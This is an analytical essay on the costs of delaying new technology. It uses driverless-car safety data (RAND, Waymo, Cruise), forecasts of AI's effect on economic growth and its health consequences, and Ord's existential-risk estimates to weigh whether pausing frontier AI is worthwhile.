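Nobody can count the patients who will die because AI has not yet designed a drug they need, but road deaths are easier to study. About 40,000 people die on US roads every year, driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and crash records exist for both human and computer drivers. Slowing the development of frontier models would hardly affect these cars, but they are the best available test of whether caution about a new technology causes deaths, and how many.

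### RAND's projection

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, asked how safe driverless cars should be before consumers can buy them. They compared allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with delaying sales until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves projected road deaths under each rule in 500 imagined futures. Their model is simple in essence:

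**road deaths = miles driven by people × their death rate + miles driven by computers × their death rate**

The user sets how both death rates change, how quickly the new cars spread, whether they make people travel more, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), the permissive rule could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths in some scenarios and did not reduce long-run deaths in any.

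RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario. If both fleets grew steadily, the second would reach each level of use about 15 years later on average, so roughly 0.75 of the 20-year launch delay would pass through to use.

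Waiting does so badly in these futures because Kalra and Groves expected the cars to learn from experience, so they would improve faster if more of them were on the road, driving more miles. The strict rule could match the permissive one only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which the researchers considered implausible.

These projections predate any large-scale use of driverless cars by a company. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, and only calculates what follows from the user's assumptions. Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, though RAND says he had no influence on the work.

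The condition that seemed implausible has since come close to being true. By June 2026, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, yet its cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo did this with a small fleet in a few cities, after more than a decade of development and testing. Its record makes the case for selling cars only slightly safer than human drivers in 2020 look weaker, but it also strengthens the case against holding back the cars that exist now.

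### Waymo's safety record

Waymo regularly publishes updated crash figures. The latest cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026, and include every crash regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes over 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
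| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's cars do least well at avoiding rear-end collisions, which have fallen by only 48% and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

Waymo's researchers compare its cars with human drivers in the same counties and on the same kind of roads, leaving out freeways. They also give more weight to the human crash rate in the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them. They make no such correction for crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

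Most of the comparison's weaknesses favour Waymo. None of the five areas gets much snow, the figures don't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly deals with the last problem by comparing Waymo with people driving recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than they did.

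The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the method and earlier results, including a 2025 paper on 56.7 million miles. Waymo staff wrote those papers. Reviewers did not check each later update, but anyone can download the figures and repeat the calculation.

The best outside check on Waymo's safety figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial bumps, and counted only the crashes they judged a person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco,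 and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't tell how safe their cars are.

Crash counts alone are misleading. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the fleet had also grown, and more than 80% of this year's crashes injured nobody. Waymo's reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six. Some of that fall must come from a change in federal rules, which until 2025 required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash.

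### Too few miles to judge deaths

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 40,000 deaths is about 1.25 per 100 million miles. At that rate we'd expect three or four deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. Even if there had been none, a fleet no safer than the average human driver would also have none about one time in thirty.

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August. In two, human drivers hit empty Waymos from behind. In the third, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw him against the side of a Waymo. Police and reporters don't consider Waymo at fault in any of them, which is encouraging, but three fatal collisions is about what we'd expect from ordinary drivers.

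Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, writes that no company has. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since speeding, drinking and distraction cause many of both, but the size of the fall in deaths is still a guess.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, also thinks the total number of deaths isn't all that matters. He imagines driverless cars cutting road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, with all 10,000 being children hit on school crossings by cars that ran red lights. Few people would accept this, although it would save 30,000 lives. His example is deliberately extreme, but Waymo's cars have had problems with school buses. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school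 bus safety violations* (2026), federal regulators are examining whether a software fix stopped the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

### What a year's delay costs

The lives that driverless cars save in a year are

**road deaths per year × share of miles the cars drive × reduction in deaths per mile**

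Cathy Chase, a road-safety campaigner, told Congress that just over 42,500 people died on US roads in 2022 and nearly 41,000 in 2023. Koopman's more recent figure is about 40,000. If driverless cars drove 10% of all miles and cut deaths per mile by 80%, they would save 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 3,200 lives a year. At half of all miles, they would save 16,000.

Waymo's present fleet is far below that. It drove about 51 million miles in the three months to June 2026, a rate of roughly 205 million a year, or one in every 15,600 miles that Americans drive. By the same formula, it saves about two lives a year. It prevents many more injuries, and Waymo estimated earlier this year that it was avoiding one serious-injury crash every eight days.

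A ban on today's fleet would therefore cause few extra deaths while it lasted. The bigger loss would come from stopping the fleet's growth. Suppose regulators froze the fleet at its present size for a year, then let it grow as it otherwise would have. It would stay a year behind, so the lives lost over ten years would equal the number the cars would have saved in the tenth year without the freeze, minus the two they now save each year.

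| Growth in miles per year | Share of US driving after ten years | Lives lost within ten years to a one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09% | about 25 |
| 50% | 0.4% | about 115 |
| 100% | 6.6% | about 2,100 |

Recent growth is closer to the first row. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and 220 million by March 2026 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). Its quarterly mileage since then suggests growth of around 30% a year, which could be too low because the totals leave out newer cities such as Dallas.

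If the driverless fleet never caught up after a one-year freeze, the eventual loss would be a full year's benefit, however fast the fleet grows. That would be about 16,000 lives if driverless cars came to drive half of all miles. Slower growth could reduce the loss by giving the frozen fleet more time to catch up and ordinary cars more time to get safer. The 16,000 estimate also assumes that factories, capital and public trust don't already limit the fleet more than regulators do.

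The 80% reduction is also a guess for most of the country, because Waymo's figures come from city streets and about two in five American road deaths happen in rural areas.

Koopman points out that cheap rides could put more cars on the road and raise total deaths. With the 10%-safer cars in RAND's first future, total deaths would rise if the cars drove more than 1.11 miles for each mile of human driving they replaced. Cars that are 80% safer would have to drive more than five miles for each mile replaced, which is hard to imagine, though passengers who switched from buses or trains would be less safe.

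### Cruise

Kalra warned in 2017 that a crash involving even a fairly safe driverless car could cause a backlash that stopped the industry. Something close to this happened to Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled.

In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, though city officials objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

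On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's managers knew about the dragging by the next morning but didn't point it out when they met regulators. They played a video instead, and a poor internet connection interrupted it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024 GM stopped funding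 the robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion.

Haste was only part of the reason Cruise failed. The company was expanding quickly with software that couldn't detect a person under the car, but if it had described the dragging on the first day, it might have been set back by months instead of shutting down. The crash also didn't stop the rest of the industry. Waymo kept its permits and opened in Los Angeles and later in Austin.

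The Cruise case still shows that releasing a technology early can delay its benefits. By the calculation above, the few million driverless miles Cruise had driven saved less than one life, even if its cars were as safe as Waymo's. Any gain from expanding in the summer of 2023 was tiny compared with the years of growth it lost. The RAND model can represent a setback like this only if the user enters it as slower uptake after an early launch. Kalra concluded that the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

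### Cities and states

State regulators decide where robotaxis may operate in California, and some cities want that power. In September 2026 San Diego's council voted to ask the state for authority over when and how the cars arrive. One councillor complained that the city hadn't known they were coming. Culver City voted to regulate where companies charge, store and clean the cars, and Santa Monica has been in a legal fight with Waymo over noise at charging depots.

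A city that kept driverless cars out would give up a measurable safety benefit. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes over 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where the company estimates human drivers would have had 11. Those crashes are worth avoiding, but they would have been spread over several years and one of the country's largest cities. If a council delayed the cars for six months to agree on rules for emergency vehicles, the delay would probably lead to less than one additional death.

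In November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars drove into stretches closed for roadworks, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways, so nobody can say yet whether the ban causes or prevents deaths. Still, crash data eventually show whether a regulator has been too strict or too lenient, evidence that drug regulators usually lack.

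### Applying the lesson to frontier AI

The arithmetic of growth applies to any new technology. Waymo's record suggests that developers can learn a lot from a small release, so limiting early access to a frontier model needn't stop them from improving it. A frontier developer that hid an accident could expect a reaction like the one Cruise faced.

Driverless cars are dangerous on a smaller scale than an AI that could cause human extinction. A car crash kills a few people at most. A software fault could affect a whole fleet at once, but the company can switch the fleet off, as Cruise did within days. Regulators who allowed driverless cars too early could withdraw them, as they can a bad drug, but they could not reverse an extinction.

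The danger from cars is also much easier to measure than the danger from superintelligence. The insurance institute could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving, and even then Waymo's 271 million miles were too few to settle a risk of about one death per 80 million miles. There is no record of past superintelligence launches to compare with. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the next system is safe, just as a few million safe miles are weak evidence that a car is.

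RAND's futures also all begin with a car that is already safer than the drivers it replaces, which makes it very hard for waiting to come out ahead. The two sides disagree about whether frontier AI would make people safer on balance. If selling driverless cars in 2020 had carried a chance of about 0.15% of killing all 340 million or so Americans, the expected deaths would have cancelled out the 520,000 lives that RAND's early launch saves. Models of road safety don't need to include such a risk, but the results of models of when to launch superintelligence depend on it.

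## Economic growth forgone

AI could also save lives by making people richer. People in rich countries live longer than people in poor ones, partly because they can pay for clean water, good food and hospitals. Supporters of fast AI development often add that even a short delay leads to an enormous long-run loss because growth compounds, but this is true of only some slowdowns.

### When a loss compounds

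Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and AI would raise this to 6%. If AI arrives a year late, the economy grows by 3% in the first year instead of 6%, and by 6% a year after that. Its output after the first year is 1.03 ÷ 1.06 of what it would have been, or about 2.8% lower. The economy never makes up this loss, so the gap stays at 2.8% and grows in dollars as the economy grows. The delayed economy reaches each level of income about six months late.

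A rough rule for short delays is

**share of output lost ≈ (growth with AI − growth without AI) × years of delay**

A lasting cut in growth compounds. If a law held annual growth at 5.5% instead of 6%, output would be 0.5% lower after one year, 13% lower after 30 years and 25% lower after 60. A one-time delay would have to last almost five years to reduce output as much as that law would in 30 years. Anyone who claims that a one-year pause will leave our grandchildren far poorer is probably treating a one-time delay as a lasting cut in growth.

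A pause is a one-time delay, and the gap in output shrinks if developers catch up afterwards. Regulation could cause a one-time delay or slow AI's progress continuously. Four months of testing before each launch would leave the economy about 1% behind permanently if developers could build the next model in the meantime. If they had to wait for approval, and each model otherwise takes a year, AI would advance at three quarters of its former speed. If the additional growth from AI also fell by a quarter, from 3 percentage points a year to 2.25, output would be 19% lower after 30 years, and the gap would still be widening.

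While a ban is in force, it acts like a lasting cut in the growth rate. Growth of 3% instead of 6% leaves output 25% lower after ten years and 58% lower after thirty. If the government lifts the ban and growth returns to 6%, the percentage gap stops widening.

History gives a rough idea of how much growth a very long ban on new automation could prevent. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), divides the work of American businesses into tasks and estimates when machines took over each one. It estimates that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, 87% of the growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and machinery) would have disappeared. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call one of their steps "heroic" because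 they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year. A ban on frontier AI would also be narrower than this scenario, since it would leave most other kinds of automation legal.

Even a lasting 2.8% gap assumes that AI raises growth permanently. AI might instead raise output by, say, 10% over a decade, after which growth returns to 3%. An economy that got AI a year late would then catch up completely, and its total loss would be 10% of one year's output, just as delaying a drug by a year loses one year of its full benefit. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, assumes something like this about research. In its model, a one-time increase in research effort leaves society with more ideas in the long run but doesn't permanently speed up their growth.

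### How much growth would AI add?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so much that the estimated loss from a year's delay varies by a factor of more than a hundred.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gives one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks a technology affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the gain would be 0.75%. Acemoglu estimated that total factor productivity would rise by at most 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his forecast that gross domestic product (GDP) would grow by a total of 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade because of AI.

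Acemoglu used estimates of what AI could do at the time, and models have improved a great deal since. His result was also sensitive to his choice of data. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

Other economists start from what Charles Jones calls weak links. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, summarizes the idea in the Conversable Economist post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more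 productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute and the other parts of the job haven't sped up.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If AI made a share *s* of the economy's work free and unlimited, and the people who used to do it didn't move to other work, output would rise by a factor of

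**(1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ))**

where *σ* is the elasticity, here below 1. Software is about 2% of the American economy. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, free software would raise output by only 2%, but free cognitive work, about half of the economy's inputs, would double it. Jones's own illustration is that replacing all cognitive labour would add 19%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.2. If the displaced workers could do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, output would at least double whatever the elasticity. Jones's figure therefore makes sense for the early years, when accountants haven't yet become electricians.

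In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth speeds up as automation produces new ideas and ideas produce more automation, but only to 2.5% by 2075. When they assume that AI makes the whole economy improve as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

The highest estimates come from researchers who expect explosive growth, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Today a country can build more machines but not more workers, so each additional machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. If AI could do everything workers do, the country could build workers as well. Doubling both machines and workers would double output, and part of the additional output could pay for more machines and AI workers, including some that do research.

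Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the hardware to run an AI equal to one worker would cost about $15,000, if the software were as efficient as the human brain. By their formula, the economy would then grow by more than 30% a year if people invested a fifth of their income, as is normal in Western countries. They also describe another route, in which AI automates so many tasks within a few years that output jumps. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that regulation could prevent it only with lasting cooperation between countries. A national or temporary slowdown might therefore only postpone explosive growth.

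Erdil and Besiroglu's research group, Epoch AI, later built *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run with their own assumptions. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI perform more tasks, and the higher output pays for more investment. A slowdown that reduced investment would therefore also reduce later investment. Very rapid construction is also expensive in the model, so an industry couldn't cheaply make up for a pause by fitting two years of building into one. The model leaves out data shortages and all technical progress outside AI.

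Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theoretical work in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically in almost any model. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself to raise growth that much.

The newest estimates fall between Acemoglu's and explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey from the winter of 2025–26 that included 69 economists. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms the best software engineers and runs companies as well as a good chief executive. In that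 scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%, compared with 2.5% overall.

The last column of the table shows, for each forecast, how far output would fall below its path if the whole effect of AI came a year later.

| Forecast | Growth AI would bring | Output lost to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate, as given by MIT | GDP 1.1% to 1.6% higher after ten years | 0.1% to 0.2% |
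| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 2.4% in 2030 instead of 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | 2.5% by 2075 instead of about 2% | 0.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists' rapid scenario | 3.5% instead of 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 5.4% in 2030 instead of 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% in 2030 instead of 2.0% | 12.5% |
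| Erdil and Besiroglu, explosive growth | 30% worldwide instead of about 3% | 21% |

The fourth row is slightly too low, because the economists' 2.5% already includes some benefit from AI. A later version of the same study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, puts experts' forecast for the rapid scenario at around 4%. It also finds that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Similarly, Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that the two camps differ mainly over how seriously they take weak links.

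Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because the blogger expects automation to come much sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In such a model, a slowdown could prevent the explosion instead of only postponing it.

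The data don't yet show who is right. Output per hour in American business has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If AI were responsible for the whole improvement, a year's delay would reduce output by about 0.7%. But part of the improvement came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the headline figure of 3.6% is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Output per hour grew by 2.1% over the full year to September. Revised figures in the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) put growth at 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth has slowed while AI has improved.

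Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reports that Goldman Sachs found the gains concentrated in technology, scientific research, engineering and consulting, where AI is most useful, but thought it too early to credit AI with all of them. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios barely differ before 2027, so we would see figures like these in any of them.

### From income to lives

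In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against income per person for countries around the world. The curve rises steeply among poor countries and is almost flat among rich ones. An extra $1,000 a year makes a large difference to how long people live in Malawi and hardly any in Switzerland.

Preston also noticed that the whole curve had moved upwards, so that people at a given income lived much longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between those decades. Most of the gain came from things like vaccines, antibiotics and public health. He later found that 10% more national income was associated with about half a year of additional life expectancy, and ten percentage points more literacy with about two years.

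Income and health might be correlated because healthy people earn more, or because something else, such as competent government, improves both. Pritchett and Summers, in *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), tried to isolate the effect of income with instrumental variables, a method that considers only income changes from sources with no other obvious link to health, such as swings in the price of a country's exports. They found that in developing countries a 10% rise in income eventually lowers infant and child mortality by 2% to 4%. They estimated that weak growth in the 1980s led to more than half a million additional child deaths in 1990 alone.

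By these figures, if a year's delay left incomes in developing countries 2.8% lower, about 27,000 to 54,000 more young children would die each year (4.67 million died in 2023). The estimate is 1,500 to 3,000 extra deaths a year under Acemoglu's forecast and 220,000 to 460,000 with explosive growth. The deaths would recur for as long as the gap lasted, so a 30-year gap of 2.8% could kill several hundred thousand children, even if child mortality kept falling.

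But this assumes that the gains from AI reach poor countries in full and have the usual effect on health there, and both assumptions are doubtful. Most of the growth forecasts are for the United States. Angus Deaton argues in *Global Patterns of Income and Health* (2006) that there is no evidence that growth improves health without the right conditions. Child mortality fell by a larger percentage in countries that grew faster, but Deaton found no correlation between growth and the absolute fall in deaths. He suspected that education and good institutions improve both growth and health. Pritchett and Summers's method is meant to rule out such common causes, but it works only if their sources of income changes have no other connection to health, which nobody can fully test.

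If Deaton is right, growth saves lives when governments spend the extra revenue on clinics, schools and sanitation. It could help most against malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, where money is scarcer than medical knowledge. But rich countries have cut health aid while their economies grew. In the United States, life expectancy fell slightly between 2014 and 2017 although GDP rose every year.

### Cowen's case for growth

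Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* that sustained growth should outweigh almost everything else in public policy. He holds that the welfare of people in the distant future matters as much as ours, which makes even small differences in growth very important. Cowen writes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were.

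Most policies help some people and hurt others, and there is no agreed way to compare their gains and losses. Cowen thinks growth also helps with this old problem in ethics, because if one society grows faster than another for long enough, nearly everyone in it will eventually be better off. He therefore wants governments to choose the policies that maximize sustainable growth, unless they violate basic human rights. He defines growth as an increase in "Wealth Plus", which counts leisure, unpaid work at home and the natural environment as well as GDP.

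Cowen's argument is strong against rules that would hold back growth for decades but much weaker against a one-time delay, because his comparison with Mexico relies on 120 years of lower growth. A single lost year would have left Americans in 1990 about 1% poorer.

Cowen also insists that growth must be sustainable. If future people count fully, the worst thing we could do to them is to end civilization. Suppose we care only about total future output, and a year's delay lowers it by 2.8% forever. The delay is still worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe that would end all output more than 2.8 percentage points less likely. Cowen has argued for pressing ahead with AI, partly because he doubts that anyone can predict its effects well enough to justify stopping. Someone who shared all his values but thought the danger was both large and reducible would have to favour delay.

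### What another dollar is worth

The 2.8-point threshold is calculated as if every dollar were equally valuable, which overstates the value of growth. A second house adds less to someone's life than a first one. If output grew by 30% a year, it would be almost 14 times as high after ten years, or 11 times with a one-year delay. Few people would risk their lives for the difference. Economists who weigh growth against catastrophe, as Charles Jones does in one of his models, usually assume that additional consumption is worth less the more people already have.

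Extra income matters less to people who are already rich, but most people are not, and for a family living on $3 a day even a 3% raise may mean more food. Additional years of life also don't lose value in the same way, since someone who already has everything money can buy may want more time to enjoy it. Taylor, who expects modest growth, suggests that decades of healthy life could matter more than AI's effect on GDP. But this is an argument about medicine rather than growth, and the size of the loss from delay then depends on cures.

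The distribution of the gains also matters. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI, but workers as a group earn only 0.5% more. Nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%. A year's delay in this scenario would cost the economy an eighth of its output but cost workers almost nothing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median respondent expects the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI advances rapidly. Workers' share of output in American business is already at its lowest since records began in 1947.

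Supporters of growth can answer that a richer country can afford to share. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP would restore the incomes of office and professional workers to what they would have been without AI, and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that no new technology has ever led to transfers on this scale, and that most people who lost their jobs to Chinese imports got no such compensation. In the standard long-run theory, though, firms keep building machines until the gains reach workers as higher wages. If that happened, a delay would still cost workers wages, but only later.

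### Lost jobs and time to adjust

The faster AI spreads, the more people lose their jobs at once. Unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches 11.9% by 2030, and 17.9% among people who started in cognitive work. These job losses could also cause deaths. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after a mass layoff.

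Slowing the spread of AI helps these workers more than delaying its arrival, because unemployment depends on how fast other employers can hire them. If AI arrives a year late but spreads just as quickly, the same number of people lose their jobs a year later. Suppose AI displaces 20 million workers over four years, and other employers can hire four million of them a year. At the end, four million are still out of work. If the same displacement took five years, those employers could hire all of them.

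The kind of slowdown that protects workers best also causes growth losses that compound. A short pause forgoes less growth but helps workers only if governments use the time. Governments will have some of that time even without a pause if Jones is right that weak links will spread the change over decades. In his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) urges governments to use the intervening years to prepare for inequality and to spend about $100 billion a year on AI safety. He also warns, in an abstract reproduced in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026), that weak links which slow AI's benefits may speed up its risks, since breaking one link, such as the financial system, can stop everything that depends on it. If the dangers come before the gains, a slowdown in the next few years would mostly postpone income that people wouldn't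 have received until much later.

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute favored retraining over other policies for displaced workers. About 72% supported it, and they expected it to bring roughly 2.8 million more Americans into the workforce if AI advanced rapidly. They saw only a 10% chance that the government would adopt it.

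## Protection from other dangers forgone

Delaying AI might also leave people exposed to disasters that AI could have prevented. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that shared people's goals could warn governments about the likely results of their decisions, help rival countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow, which would make waiting for safer AI risky too.

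### Risks that build up and risks run once

A family living below a weak dam runs a small risk every year, and the longer it stays, the more likely it is to be at home when the dam breaks. Researchers call this a state risk because it comes from remaining in a dangerous state. If the only way out is a boat trip across a rough lake, the family might drown on the way. Researchers call this a transition risk because the family faces it only once, when it leaves.

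Damon Binder has proposed a rule for choosing when to launch superintelligence. Delay makes sense while the launch is quickly becoming safer, but the launch should go ahead once further waiting would add more danger from things like nuclear weapons and engineered viruses than it removes from the launch. This comparison assumes that the world will be safe after a successful launch and that building superintelligence doesn't increase the other dangers.

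### A calculation from Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of these dangers would lead to an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, which he defines as extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said whether the largest of these risks had risen or fallen.

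| Danger | Chance within 100 years (2020) | Ord's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | mixed |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | below 1 in 2,000 | not discussed |
| AI that doesn't share human goals | 1 in 10 | mixed |

Without AI, these dangers come to about 3.5% a century, or 0.035% a year. Suppose superintelligence would remove all of them, and launching it today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Waiting a year then makes a catastrophe less likely only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.035 percentage points, to below 9.965%. (Strictly, the threshold is nearer 0.032 points, because a launch that fails protects nobody.)

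Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would mean ten more years of exposure to other dangers, a risk of 0.35%. By this measure, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% risk from superintelligence to less than 9.65%.

A 0.035% annual chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people equals an average of 2.8 million deaths a year, less than a twentieth of the 62 million people who already die each year. For people alive today, cures therefore matter much more than protection from extinction. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse whether AI or a virus causes it, so the threshold stays at 0.035 percentage points.

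Other assumptions change the threshold as follows.

| Assumption | Cut in AI risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|
| Ord's estimates, and AI removes all the danger | 0.035 points |
| AI removes only half of it | 0.018 points |
| Engineered pandemics are a third as likely as Ord thought | 0.013 points |
| Engineered pandemics are three times as likely | 0.10 points |
| Ord's remaining categories count too | 0.09 points |

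The last row adds other environmental damage (1 in 1,000), dangers such as nanotechnology and lasting tyranny (1 in 50), and dangers nobody has foreseen (1 in 30). AI probably would not remove all of these, since it could help a tyrant stay in power.

The initial risk from AI also affects whether a delay is worthwhile. If that risk were 0.1% instead of 10%, a year's wait would have to remove more than a third of it to be justified on this measure. If it were below 0.035%, even removing all of it would not justify waiting a year.

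More than nine tenths of the 3.5% comes from engineered pandemics, so the result depends heavily on one guess. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought even that range was too confident, and couldn't tell whether Ord's figure for AI included the risk from people misusing it. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the attack might count on both sides of the comparison. The average risk over a century may also be wrong for the year of the delay.

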